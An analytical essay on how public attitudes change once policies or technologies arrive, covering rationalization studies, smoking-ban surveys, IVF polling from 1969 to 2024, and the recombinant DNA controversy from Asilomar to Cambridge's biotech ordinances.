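For her first study, she surveyed San Francisco residents about the city's ban on selling plastic water bottles, 29 of them the day before it began and 50 the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. The second group thought the ban less inconvenient and less of a threat to people's rights. But the two groups were different people, and both were so small that a few strong supporters in the second could explain the result.

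The second study was stronger. Laurin asked smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking they did in parks, on restaurant patios and in other places where a new law was about to ban it. She asked 127 of them again two days before the law took effect, and 121 two days after. Those who answered before the law gave about the same figures as the first time. Those who answered afterwards said they had smoked less in the banned places than they had originally reported. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* suggests that they may have changed their answers to make the law seem less of a burden. Two days of obeying the ban could also have affected how much they remembered usually smoking in those places.

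In the third study, Laurin surveyed the same 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, shortly before his inauguration in January 2017, and in the three days after it. After the inauguration, participants were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about Trump as more negative. The same pattern appeared among people who had preferred another candidate, people who disliked his performance at the inauguration, and people who said they had learned nothing new about him.

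Attitudes shifted so quickly that experience of the new situation is unlikely to be the cause, which makes rationalization a plausible explanation. But the last surveys took place within about a week of each change, so they don't show whether the shift lasted. The comparison between people who became more positive and people who became more negative also doesn't show how much anyone's attitude shifted.

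In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, Laurin notes that people often go on intensely disliking the way things are instead of rationalizing it. She thinks they rationalize most when a situation feels real and they see no way out of it. If so, people who believe a technology is here to stay may become less critical of it, whether or not it has proved safe. People who still hope to stop it would have less reason to change their minds.

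### How support for a rule changes after it takes effect

Studies of smoking bans cover a longer period. France banned smoking in bars and restaurants in January 2008. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law*, Fong, Craig and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 1,700 smokers and 500 non-smokers before the ban, then surveyed as many of them as they could again in 2008 and 2012. The table gives the share who supported each ban.

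| | Winter 2006–07, before the ban | Autumn 2008 | Autumn 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers, ban in bars | 29% | 61% | 77% |
| Non-smokers, ban in bars | 62% | 82% | 88% |
| Smokers, ban in restaurants | 53% | 77% | 88% |
| Non-smokers, ban in restaurants | 80% | 90% | 94% |

Support for the smoking ban rose most among smokers, who had the most to lose from it. Their support kept rising for years, so immediate rationalization cannot be the whole explanation. People could see that the ban worked. Before it, more than nine in ten visitors to bars had seen someone smoking inside on their last visit, and by autumn 2008 only about one in 25 had.

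In the French study, more than a quarter of the participants dropped out between one survey and the next, and the researchers replaced them with new people. The study also had no comparison group in a country without a ban, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. In New Zealand, for example, much of the increase in support for smoke-free bars came before the law. *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand* reports that support rose from 56% to 69% in the five months around the start of the ban, and from 22% to 42% among smokers, but overall support had almost doubled since 2001.

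People can become more convinced of a smoking ban's benefits while also seeing more drawbacks. *Before and after study of bar workers' perceptions* followed 220 bar workers in Ireland. Before the Irish ban, about three-quarters agreed that it would make bars more comfortable and that workers' health required it. Afterwards, more than 90% did. They also became more likely to say that the ban kept customers away and made smokers smoke more at home. If they had only been rationalizing, they should have played down these drawbacks. It seems more likely that they noticed both good and bad effects and thought the good ones mattered more.

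Support does not rise after every smoking ban. *Public support for smoke-free policies in outdoor areas and (semi-)private places* reviewed 12 before-and-after studies of bans in places such as playgrounds, hospital grounds and university campuses. Support rose significantly in six studies and did not change significantly in the other six. In two of the studies without a significant change, support fell just after the ban began and later recovered. Only one of the 12 studies compared a place that adopted a ban with one that didn't, and it found a significant rise.

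*Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (Reynolds, 2025) describes a larger comparison by Armin Granulo and colleagues, who analysed almost 50,000 answers to European Union surveys from 2005 and 2006. Opposition to workplace smoking bans was higher in countries that planned one for the coming year, and it fell considerably in places such as Belgium and Scotland after their bans began. The team could compare these places with countries whose rules had not changed, so a general shift in European opinion is a less likely explanation here than in the French study.

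They also ran experiments to find out why. In one, 719 people imagined a 30% tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat. Those told the tax was still to come reported more anger at the government than those told it was already in force. In another, 600 people imagined a ban on driving to work. They thought more about what they would lose when the ban lay in the future, and more about the benefits to society when it was already in place. Participants only imagined these policies, so the experiments are better evidence about how people think than about how much support a real tax would gain.

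None of this contradicts Wlezien's thermostatic model, because a smoker may come to like smoke-free bars and still see no need for further restrictions.

Smoking bans are also unusually likely to win people over, because they change what ordinary people do and everyone in a bar can smell the cleaner air. A law that makes companies test products before selling them takes little from most voters, so they would have little initial resentment to get over. Its main benefit would be preventing accidents, and nobody can see an accident that didn't happen. Support for such a law could easily start high and then hardly change.

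## Polls on in vitro fertilization since 1969

IVF is the usual example of a fear that faded, but writers disagree about whether the public ever feared it. Ronald Bailey, in Reason, says that "revulsion swiftly gave way to approval" once the first IVF baby was born healthy. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American organization critical of "designer babies", replies that "some people are trying to rewrite the history" and that the public reacted to the birth with "fascination and approval". Bailey's account would make IVF a precedent for other technologies that repel people today, while the Center's would mean there was little public fear to fade.

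### A poll taken before there was a baby

Bailey's evidence of early hostility is Harris's 1969 "against God's will" poll. The result is hard to interpret because Bailey gives neither the exact percentage nor the wording of the question. People can think something is against God's will, or at least against their church's teaching, and still not oppose it. The Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), a collection of papers for a panel advising the US government, includes an August 1978 poll in which 56% of American Catholics favoured IVF, although their church had called it "illicit".

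Some people who objected to IVF in 1969 may also have pictured a different technology, one that grew a fetus outside the womb. The physiologist Robert Edwards and the obstetrician Patrick Steptoe had just reported growing human embryos in the laboratory through their earliest stages. They planned to move each embryo to a woman's womb within days. But Life magazine followed with a cover that showed a fetus in a Petri dish, complete with umbilical cord and placenta, according to historians at the University of Cambridge.

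Most Americans had probably given IVF little thought. The sociologist Bernard Barber told the Ethics Advisory Board that concern in the early 1970s was confined to "small and knowledgeable elites". Even the Hastings Center Report, which explained bioethics to a wider audience, published nothing on human IVF between 1970 and the summer of 1978. Leon Kass, one of the best-known critics of IVF, similarly recalled that people had debated it in bioethics circles and college classrooms, but that the popular press had paid it only occasional attention (Kass 1979).

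Those elites were indeed alarmed. The theologian Paul Ramsey told the same panel that the country should not allow IVF, "not now, not ever", partly because it might produce a damaged child, according to Americans United for Life's *On In Vitro Fertilization* (2021). The US government also stopped funding IVF research in the 1970s. But this is evidence about theologians, doctors and officials. Bailey's only evidence about everyone else is the Harris poll.

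### Two polls from the same weekend in 1978

Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. Gallup began interviewing Americans ten days later, and 93% of them had heard or read about her. Of those, 42% could correctly explain how IVF worked.

Gallup then described the procedure to all respondents and told them that some people opposed it because they felt it was "not natural", while others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child "when otherwise it would be impossible". 60% said the favourable view was closer to their own, and 27% said the unfavourable one was. On another question, 53% said they would be willing to use IVF themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003), Gallup's retrospective on the poll, reports a sample of 2,684 adults and puts opposition at 28%, a one-point difference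 that is probably due to rounding.

Gallup's wording could have biased the answers. Gallup set a vague complaint against a concrete benefit to a married couple, and mentioned neither risks to the child nor the fate of unused embryos. People who opposed IVF for those reasons had to agree that it was "not natural". That phrase therefore came from Gallup, not from the 28% in Patricia Stapleton's comparison.

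The polling company Louis Harris and Associates surveyed 1,501 American women for Parents Magazine on the same weekend. Harris asked whether they approved of the procedure and then let them give reasons in their own words. Among the women who disapproved, 47% said it was unnatural and 30% gave moral or religious reasons. So only about 11% of all the women (47% of the 24% who disapproved) volunteered the objection that Gallup had supplied.

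The table compares the Harris result with the answers of the women in Gallup's sample.

| Women polled in August 1978 | In favour | Against | Unsure | In favour, among women with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, which supplied a reason for each side | 61% | 29% | 10% | 68% |
| Harris, which let women give their own reasons | 52% | 24% | 24% | 68% |

In both polls, women who took a side favoured IVF by almost the same ratio, about two to one. Gallup's question seems to have led undecided women to choose a side without changing that ratio. Two differences between the polls could have cancelled each other out, but the simplest explanation is that the ratio reflects the views of women who had an opinion.

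Their approval came with conditions that Gallup's question could not measure. In the Harris survey, 85% thought married couples who could not otherwise have children should be able to use IVF. But 63% would have prohibited it until further testing showed whether it caused birth defects, and only 24% wanted it available immediately. So at least 15% of the women both approved of IVF and wanted a temporary ban (52% + 63% − 100%). Support for rules was higher than disapproval of the technology, as it is for AI today.

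Gallup also began its report by saying that most Americans would approve of federal funding for IVF research, but none of the questions it printed mentioned government money. Harris did ask about federal funding, and found that 50% of women opposed it and 42% favoured it.

Gallup's claim that understanding was "a key" to people's attitudes has a similar problem. Among people who could explain the procedure, 75% favoured it, compared with 53% of those who could not. But people who had been to college were much better at explaining IVF than those who had left after grade school, and were also much more likely to favour it (74% to 30%). Education, or something that goes with it, could account for both the understanding and the support. Early polls on nanotechnology can mislead in the same way.

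The Center for Genetics and Society is right about the public mood in August 1978. Its account is weaker on the years before Louise Brown's birth, which the 1978 polls do not cover. Bailey may well be right that approval rose after 1969, but his two polls asked different questions, so he can't say by how much. The evidence best fits the view that a small group of experts was alarmed and the much larger public had no settled opinion until it heard about Brown, which makes IVF a poor example of a widespread fear that faded.

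### The baby, the family and the newspapers

By the time Gallup and Harris asked their questions, people had seen a healthy child and read months of mostly friendly press coverage of her and her parents. In *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, Dow (2018) examined more than 140 articles from Britain's national daily newspapers. The newspapers had shown little interest in IVF before 1978. When they began covering the pregnancy in April of that year, they treated it as a story about a marriage, with the science in the background.

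The Daily Mail, a conservative paper, had bought exclusive access to Louise Brown's family. Louise later said her parents received an initial £60,000, though rival papers reported £325,000. The Mail's star columnist described Louise's mother, Lesley, as a "shy, home-loving introvert" who was terrified of needles but wanted a child so badly that she went through with the treatment. Louise's father, John, a railway lorry driver, told The Sun he had driven taxis until four in the morning to pay for Lesley's operations.

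Dow found that the newspapers never portrayed the couple negatively and said little about the moral status of embryos, though journalists could have told a less flattering story. John already had two daughters and had given one up for adoption. Lesley had signed a contract agreeing to end the pregnancy if doctors found an abnormality, which a newspaper that often disapproved of abortion might have condemned.

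The coverage also exposed American readers to critics. Time's *The First Test Tube Baby* quoted the editor of the Daily Express as saying, "We could get baby farms, mass-produced kids, 1984 six years early!" In Time's *To Fool or Not with Mother Nature*, the British politician Leo Abse asked "how far we play God" and whether doctors would end up treating people like farm animals. Time itself judged that the Browns' treatment "fell far short of ushering in a Brave New World".

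A television documentary went further than the newspapers in trying to win people over. Dow (2019), in *Looking into the Test Tube*, interviewed its producer, Peter Williams, who had wanted to show the public that IVF was safe and morally acceptable. The film showed a nurse weighing the six-week-old baby and exclaiming at how heavy she was, and Edwards putting an egg and sperm together in a dish. Williams put common objections to Edwards and Steptoe but interviewed nobody who held them. The film can't explain the August polls, because it was broadcast in Britain on 7 September and reached American viewers only the following year. It may have helped keep opinion favourable afterwards, but Dow had no data on how viewers responded.

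Nobody can separate the effects of the baby, the family and the coverage, because they all came at once. The coverage may have influenced women's views, since those who approved of IVF gave Harris reasons that matched how newspapers told the story. Of these women, 61% said that IVF helped people who wanted children and 31% that it gave them an alternative. Personal experience may have mattered too, since 28% of the women had either tried for a year without getting pregnant or been told by a doctor that they would have trouble having a baby.

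Approval was also much higher for the kind of family in the story. Among the women, 85% would have allowed IVF for infertile married couples, but only 22% for infertile single women, 21% for unmarried couples and 11% for gay or lesbian people.

The baby's good health seems to have done less to settle whether IVF was safe. If IVF had caused serious defects in one child in ten, the first child would still have had a 90% chance of being healthy. Most women in the Harris survey apparently understood this, since they wanted more tests even after reading about a healthy girl. Better evidence required following many IVF children for years.

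### Twenty years of one question in Australia

Australia has the best record of how opinion changed afterwards, because pollsters there asked the same question 14 times. Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003), in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, report that in July 1981, soon after Australian clinics had announced a series of pregnancies and births, 77% of respondents approved of IVF for married couples who could not have children. In November 2001, 86% approved. Each survey covered about 1,000 people.

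Approval rose unevenly between those two polls. It fell by eight points in the year after the first, which Kovacs and colleagues think may have been a reaction to publicity about doctors discarding surplus embryos. Approval averaged about 75% across the surveys from July 1982 to January 1997, slightly below where it had started, and about 86% in the surveys of 2000 and 2001. By then, nearly two in every 100 babies born in Australia were conceived through IVF, so many people must have known a family that had used it.

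The 11-point rise in support is too large to be chance. Familiarity is a plausible cause, but a large majority already supported IVF before the rise. The Australian polls never found a majority against IVF, so they can't show that familiarity overcomes revulsion.

Approval of some less conventional uses rose, but many people still disapproved. In 1982, 45% of Australians approved of couples donating spare embryos to other couples, 30% disapproved and 25% were undecided. By 1993 approval had reached 65% and disapproval was still 30%, so the net gain came entirely from the undecided. Approval of access to donor sperm for lesbian women rose from 7% in 1993 to 31% in 2000, though 59% still disapproved.

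Surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for a couple, did not gain acceptance in the same way. In 1982, when the question did not mention payment, 32% approved and 44% disapproved. In 1993, 53% approved of unpaid surrogacy, but 59% disapproved of paid surrogacy. When asked about payment, many people accepted unpaid surrogacy but rejected the paid form.

### Why the embryo dispute outlasted acceptance

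In most IVF treatment, doctors create more embryos than they use. The philosopher LeRoy Walters reviewed the ethical literature for the Ethics Advisory Board and found that it discussed the moral status of the embryo more often than any issue except the risk to the future child. Two Catholic scholars, André Hellegers and Richard McCormick, pointed out that before Lesley Brown's treatment succeeded, about 200 embryos had died after Edwards and Steptoe transferred them to women. They argued that people who are unsure how to value an early human life should give it the benefit of the doubt.

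Edwards replied that many people already accepted the loss of embryos, since they accepted contraceptive coils, which almost certainly expel some from the womb. The theologian George Lobo noted that about half of all embryos die naturally in their first two weeks, and thought that they were not yet human persons at that stage. Healthy births could reassure people who feared for the child, but they could not settle this dispute over what an embryo is, so people who thought that discarding an embryo was killing had no reason to change their minds.

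Walters hoped that technology would reduce the disagreement. He wrote that doctors would resolve much of the problem if they fertilized one egg at a time and froze the remaining eggs. Instead, clinics came to store frozen embryos, and disposing of unused ones became a common part of treatment.

In February 2024, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that embryos count as children under state law. Clinics in the state stopped offering IVF because they feared liability if embryos were destroyed. The ruling drew public attention to a question most people rarely had to consider. That May, Gallup included IVF in its annual survey of moral issues for the first time and reported the results in *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*.

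In that survey, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it morally wrong. Few Americans now object to the procedure itself, but the 22-point difference from 1978 does not measure how much opinion changed, because the two surveys asked different questions. Among weekly churchgoers, 63% approved, compared with 91% of people who seldom or never attend.

On destroying embryos, opinion was almost evenly divided, much as it had been in 1978.

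| Poll | Question | Accept or would allow it | Object or would ban it | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, August 1978, women only | May doctors discard all but one of the fertilized eggs? | 45% | 40% | 14% |
| Gallup, May 2024 | Is destroying frozen IVF embryos morally acceptable? | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| AP-NORC, June 2024 | Should destroying IVF embryos be illegal? | About a third | A quarter | 4 in 10 |

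Among people who took a side, 53% accepted the destruction of embryos in both the Harris and the Gallup poll. The match is partly luck, because the questions and samples differ, and opinion could have moved in the 46 years between the polls. But there is no sign that people became more accepting of discarding embryos as they became more accepting of IVF. In 2024, 82% of Americans thought IVF was acceptable and 43% thought destroying the embryos was wrong, so at least 25% held both views.

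AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) suggests that many of these views are not firm. When given the option, 4 in 10 respondents said they neither favoured nor opposed a ban on destroying embryos. Many of the people in Gallup's evenly split poll would therefore probably rather not choose a side.

Large majorities of Republicans and Democrats accept IVF, but the parties disagree about the legal status of embryos. Gallup found that 64% of Republicans wanted to give embryos some of the legal protections that people have, while 73% of Democrats opposed this. They disagree probably because of abortion, which raises the same question about early human life and had already divided Americans before Louise Brown was born. In the Harris survey of 1978, women who favoured legal abortion were more likely than other women to approve of IVF. Opinion on embryos therefore fits the theory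 of cultural cognition much better than opinion on IVF as a whole does.

A small minority still rejects the whole procedure because of how it treats embryos. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, responded to Gallup's poll by saying that IVF can never be morally acceptable. Most politicians have avoided that conclusion. Many Republicans who wanted legal rights for embryos also said they supported IVF. Within weeks of the Alabama ruling, the state passed a law that shielded clinics from prosecution. The clinics reopened, but the law did not settle whether an embryo is a child.

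## Recombinant DNA: the alarm of the 1970s and the demand for rules in the 1980s

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, a technique called gene splicing. They usually put the joined DNA into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and can use it to make valuable proteins such as human insulin.

The biologists doing recombinant DNA research were the first to worry about it. So alarm from the people building AI is less unusual than the columnist Boran supposed.

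### The biologists' alarm

In the summer of 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told a class on animal viruses that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into the bacterium *E. coli*. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), the teacher, Robert Pollack, insisted that she stop. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so bacteria that escaped from the laboratory might settle in people's intestines and spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. Mertz had not seriously considered this risk before, and she gave up the project. Her supervisor, Paul Berg, saw no real danger at first but postponed the experiment after months of discussion.

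Two years later the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a method that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. The scientists who heard him were excited, but they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. They also decided, by a narrow majority, to publish their request in the journal *Science*, according to *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a 1981 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Academy set up a committee under Berg, which published its own letter in July 1974, asking scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the risks.

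Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that every scientist observed this voluntary moratorium, although some disagreed with it. Biologists worried about drug-resistant microbes and new plant diseases as well as cancer-causing gut bacteria, but nobody had good evidence about the danger, so they mostly had to argue from general principles. One sceptic, Bernard Davis, reasoned that engineered organisms would be at a disadvantage in natural selection and so would not threaten the public.

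About 140 scientists held the promised meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They kept the moratorium for some experiments and let most others resume with physical containment (laboratories that keep microbes in) and biological containment (strains unlikely to spread to people). James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, had since changed his mind and voted against the final statement.

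In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued guidelines based largely on the Asilomar discussions. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the safest experiments to P4 for the most dangerous. Scientists had to follow them to receive NIH money, but private companies did not take that money, so they were free to ignore the guidelines.

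The historian Robin Scheffler dates the peak of biologists' concern to 1974. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) argues that by the time of the Asilomar meeting, most of those present were asking how the research should proceed rather than whether it should. Some biologists remained worried, and in August 1975, 48 of them signed a petition complaining that a draft of the guidelines was much weaker than what the meeting had accepted. But many who had originally wanted restrictions soon found the final guidelines too strict, according to a 1982 article from the American Scientific Affiliation, an organization of Christians in science. They complained that researchers in countries with looser rules were making good progress, so a lower estimate of the danger was not their only reason for changing their minds.

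### Why Cambridge took up the question as biologists relaxed

In early 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in the crowded city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. It advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. Several Harvard biologists objected to the plan, as did Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, which warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. In June a Boston weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary showed it to Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

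Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. But he also represented factory neighbourhoods whose residents had long lived with industrial hazards, and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work. At hearings he called, he asked whether such experiments would be safer in a laboratory far from any city. When a Harvard biochemist assured him that the research was safe, Vellucci recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River.

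In Scheffler's account, the hearings turned a question of national research policy into one of local public health, over which the city had legal power. That summer the council halted all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a board of residents to judge the danger. Its members included clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research with more precautions than NIH required. The council then banned P4 experiments, made the NIH guidelines compulsory, and created a committee to oversee the universities' safety committees.

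David Baltimore, a Nobel prizewinner at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organize Asilomar. Now he complained to MIT's provost that Cambridge prohibited research that NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote.

Congress nearly passed a law on recombinant DNA research but had dropped the idea by mid-1978. NIH began to loosen its guidelines that year, and by 2015 they placed few limits on the research. Grace says NIH relaxed them as new information emerged, including results from experiments on the hazard. Scheffler adds that loosening federal rules fitted the Reagan administration's policy of deregulating business in the 1980s.

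People in towns that had not yet faced the question of recombinant DNA research were still worried after Congress had moved on. In early 1981 about 200 residents of Somerville, next to Cambridge, met to discuss a laboratory that a new company, the Genetics Institute, wanted to open there. Its founder, the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. A local politician asked in reply how people in Somerville were supposed to feel if the research had frightened scientists only five years earlier. The company gave up on the site.

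The theory of social amplification can explain the delay. Newspapers and politicians had spread the scientists' warning to the public, but the scientists' later change of mind had apparently not reached Somerville, or had not convinced people there. Residents also had less reason to accept the laboratory, since they would bear any risk without sharing in the discoveries.

The residents who attend a hearing about a laboratory are usually those who feel most strongly about it, so these hearings can't show how widespread the worry was.

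### What Americans thought in 1986

Good national figures exist only from the 1980s. *Ohio and South Carolina Business Attitudes Toward Biotechnology* (Barton, 1987) reviewed earlier surveys for Monsanto, a company with an interest in the subject. The earliest, from 1979 to 1981, covered only people who were interested in science or knew something about it. In a 1983 poll, 70% of Americans had heard the term "genetic engineering", and almost two-thirds wanted its development to proceed cautiously. In a different poll in 1985, 44% had never heard the term or could not say what it brought to mind. *U.S. Doesn't Know Beans About Genes* (Agres) describes another survey, in which 39% had not heard of it.

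The Office of Technology Assessment's *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987) gives the most detailed picture. Louis Harris and Associates interviewed 1,273 adults for it between 30 October and 17 November 1986. The table shows some of the answers from its chapter *The Future of Biotechnology*.

| Statement or question | Agree or yes | Disagree or no | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research into genetic engineering should continue | 82% | 13% | 5% |
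| The potential danger from altered cells and microbes makes strict regulation necessary | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| The risks of genetic engineering have been greatly exaggerated | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| We have no business meddling with nature | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| It would be better not to know how to alter cells genetically | 33% | 65% | 2% |

At least 32% of Americans (55% + 77% − 100%) thought both that people had greatly exaggerated the risks and that the danger made strict regulation necessary. These views are compatible, since someone can think that newspapers greatly exaggerate the danger of flying and still want the government to inspect aircraft. At least 59% (82% + 77% − 100%) wanted both research and strict rules, roughly the position the Cambridge board had taken.

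Even among people who thought it would be better not to know how to alter cells, 63% wanted research to continue. Perhaps they thought it was too late to go back, or that stopping would mean losing new medicines.

In response to a separate question, only 52% said genetically engineered products were at least somewhat likely to be a serious danger to people or the environment. So at least 25% of Americans (77% − 52%) thought the potential danger made strict regulation necessary without thinking that serious harm was likely. This makes sense if they were thinking of a rare but terrible accident, the kind of hazard that research on dread suggests people will keep wanting to control.

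People also seemed to care whether anyone knew the size of the risk. The interviewers asked about an engineered organism that would greatly increase farm production but might wipe out some local plants or fish. 55% would have approved its use if the chance of this was 1 in 1,000, but only 46% if the chance was "unknown, but very remote".

The 77% figure is an imperfect measure of support for rules, because the statement combined a claim about danger with a demand for regulation. People who wanted rules but saw little danger, like the unworried people who wanted drone licences, could not easily express that view. People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them, which may have raised both the 55% and the 77%. But respondents did not agree with everything, since two-thirds rejected the idea that it would be better not to know.

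This support also didn't show that the subject mattered much to people. Only 35% said they had heard or read a fair amount about genetic engineering, and only 19% had heard of any potential dangers from its products. Most of the people who wanted strict rules can't have been following the argument over NIH's guidelines, so the thermostatic model probably doesn't explain their answers. More likely, they applied a general belief that the government should control powerful new technologies.

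The survey also can't show whether the fear of the 1970s had faded, because it had no earlier version for comparison. According to *Environmental Applications of Biotechnology*, another chapter of the report, the survey did not ask about microbes escaping from a laboratory by accident. By 1986 the public argument had moved to organisms that companies wanted to release on purpose, such as bacteria to protect strawberries from frost. When asked about such organisms, 46% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that they would mutate into a deadly disease, though only 13% thought it very likely. Some of these respondents may have had the 1970s fear in a new form.

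Some writers nevertheless used the survey as evidence that fear fades with knowledge. Richard Godown, who spoke for the biotechnology industry, wrote in *Public, Industry Agree on Biotech* that the survey's most important message was that "knowledge dispels concern". College graduates were less likely than people without a high school diploma to say it would be better not to know how to alter cells (19% versus 43%). But this comparison is between different people, so it has the same weakness as the early polls on nanotechnology.

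Comparisons with other polls show no clear trend either. *Mixed views of biotech*, a notice in *Science*, reports that 62% of Americans in 1986 thought the benefits of science would outweigh its risks, up from 58% in a 1980 Harris survey. But the question was about science as a whole, and four points is about the most that chance would usually produce between two polls of this size. A later comparison, about genetic engineering itself, suggests that concern rose. BioWorld reported a Harris poll from around the time of the film *Jurassic Park* (1993), in which 60% thought that engineered animals, plants or bacteria were likely to pose a serious threat, compared with 52% for a similar question in 1986. The wording differed slightly, and the later poll also asked about the film, in which engineered dinosaurs kill people. Even so, the two results don't support the idea that concern faded in the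 seven years between them.

### How Cambridge's rules came to suit the industry

The Cambridge committee barely survived after the public lost interest, although Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts that agencies created during an alarm will outlast it. In 1978 the city accidentally repealed its recombinant DNA rules while passing another ordinance, and nobody seems to have noticed until a company asked about them. By 1979 the committee had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce anything.

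The company, Biogen, wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980. One of its investors had warned against the city because of the rules. But Biogen's scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and neighbouring towns without rules turned out to be riskier, because any of them might start its own fight over the research after the company had signed a lease. A Biogen executive said that in Cambridge the battle "has been fought".

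Biogen therefore helped the city revive and rewrite its ordinance. The company accepted inspections, health checks for workers and fees to pay for the oversight. Its main demand was that the city approve a site once instead of reconsidering the permit every year, because it did not want to spend millions of dollars on a building it might later have to close. The council passed the new rules in April 1981 by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. After its failure in Somerville and another dispute in Boston, the Genetics Institute moved to Cambridge the next year.

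Judging by public meetings, concern in Cambridge seemed to be falling by then. In 1980 a woman who had served on the residents' board told a hearing that she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened" of Biogen's plans. When the company asked to expand in 1982, no residents came to object. Biogen was now promising jobs and taxes to a city that had lost much of its industry, so people may still have seen a risk but decided that the benefits were worth it. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that Vellucci privately promised his support but warned, "I'm going to roast you" at the public hearing.

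An accident in June 1982 tested this new acceptance. A Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, just what Vellucci had said might happen. The company's president had to collect water samples from the sewers and answer questions from city officials. But Biogen insisted the bacteria were harmless, and a year later Vellucci was joking about the company's tax payments at the opening of its new plant.

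Over the following decades more towns adopted rules, even as open opposition became rarer, and by 2024 about 90 Massachusetts communities had them. Scheffler found that much of the pressure for rules came from the industry. Laboratories were expensive to build, and banks did not want to finance one that angry neighbours might block, so they asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had its approval. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade group, offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's. In 2009 it began rating towns from "bronze" to "platinum", and adopting such an ordinance was the clearest way to get the top rating.

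This does not prove that strict rules attracted the industry. Biogen might have chosen Cambridge for its universities even if the city had had no rules, and firms in California often moved to avoid them. Genentech, for instance, went to industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere. The Massachusetts companies valued predictability and preferred a town with known rules to one that was still undecided.

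The companies also thought public concern might return. Firefighters once refused to enter Biogen's building after a false alarm because they were afraid of what was inside. In 2022, opponents of planned laboratories in Revere, a city near Boston, mentioned theories that COVID-19 had escaped from a lab. Probably few residents would have named biotechnology as a major problem in the years between, but a new site or disease could quickly remind them of it.

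### What the biologists left out

Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 revived the argument over whether the scientists had asked the right question. At a new conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar", the historian Luis Campos described three competing accounts of the original meeting, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Some remember it as a model of scientists taking responsibility for their work, some think it disrupted good research for no reason, and some see it as an elite making decisions that belonged to everyone.

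The third group points out that the organizers excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people from the programme. The meeting also largely left out the question of who would profit. Yi notes that Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before the meeting on its safety, and that Berg already knew of the university's plans.

According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025), people had been debating these wider questions since the early 1960s, when some eminent biologists talked openly of cloning and improving human beings. The Asilomar conference narrowed the debate to laboratory safety. The Cambridge board, though made up of ordinary residents, did the same when it declared the "philosophical issues" beyond its task.

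Concentrating on safety made sense. The meeting lasted only a few days, biologists had no special authority on ethics, and a gut bacterium that spread cancer would have been an urgent problem. They could also agree on containment. But experiments with bacteria could only answer questions about bacteria. Reassuring results gave people who objected to companies owning genes, or to scientists redesigning children, no reason to change their minds, just as the birth of healthy IVF babies did not settle the debate over the status of embryos.

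In West Germany, where the wider questions stayed open, public controversy peaked in the mid-1980s, about a decade after it had in America. It combined recombinant DNA with IVF, cloning and embryo research, and many German critics saw the new biology as a return to Nazi eugenics. Molecular biologists complained that the public was confusing separate subjects, but Brandt points out that some of their own predecessors had first connected them. Brandt relies on books, articles and speeches rather than polls, so her history can't show how many Germans were worried. But German biologists had access to the same safety evidence as Americans, and it did not stop the dispute from growing.

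Some critics think the scientists' approach damaged trust. The scholar J. Benjamin Hurlbut argues, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence for a while but has "engendered reactive distrust" in the long run. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarizes an editorial in which Shobita Parthasarathy suggests that Asilomar's reputation as a success may have kept scientists from considering the public's concerns. Both claims are hard to test, because distrust of biotechnology has many possible causes and nobody can know how people would have felt if the 1975 meeting had included them.

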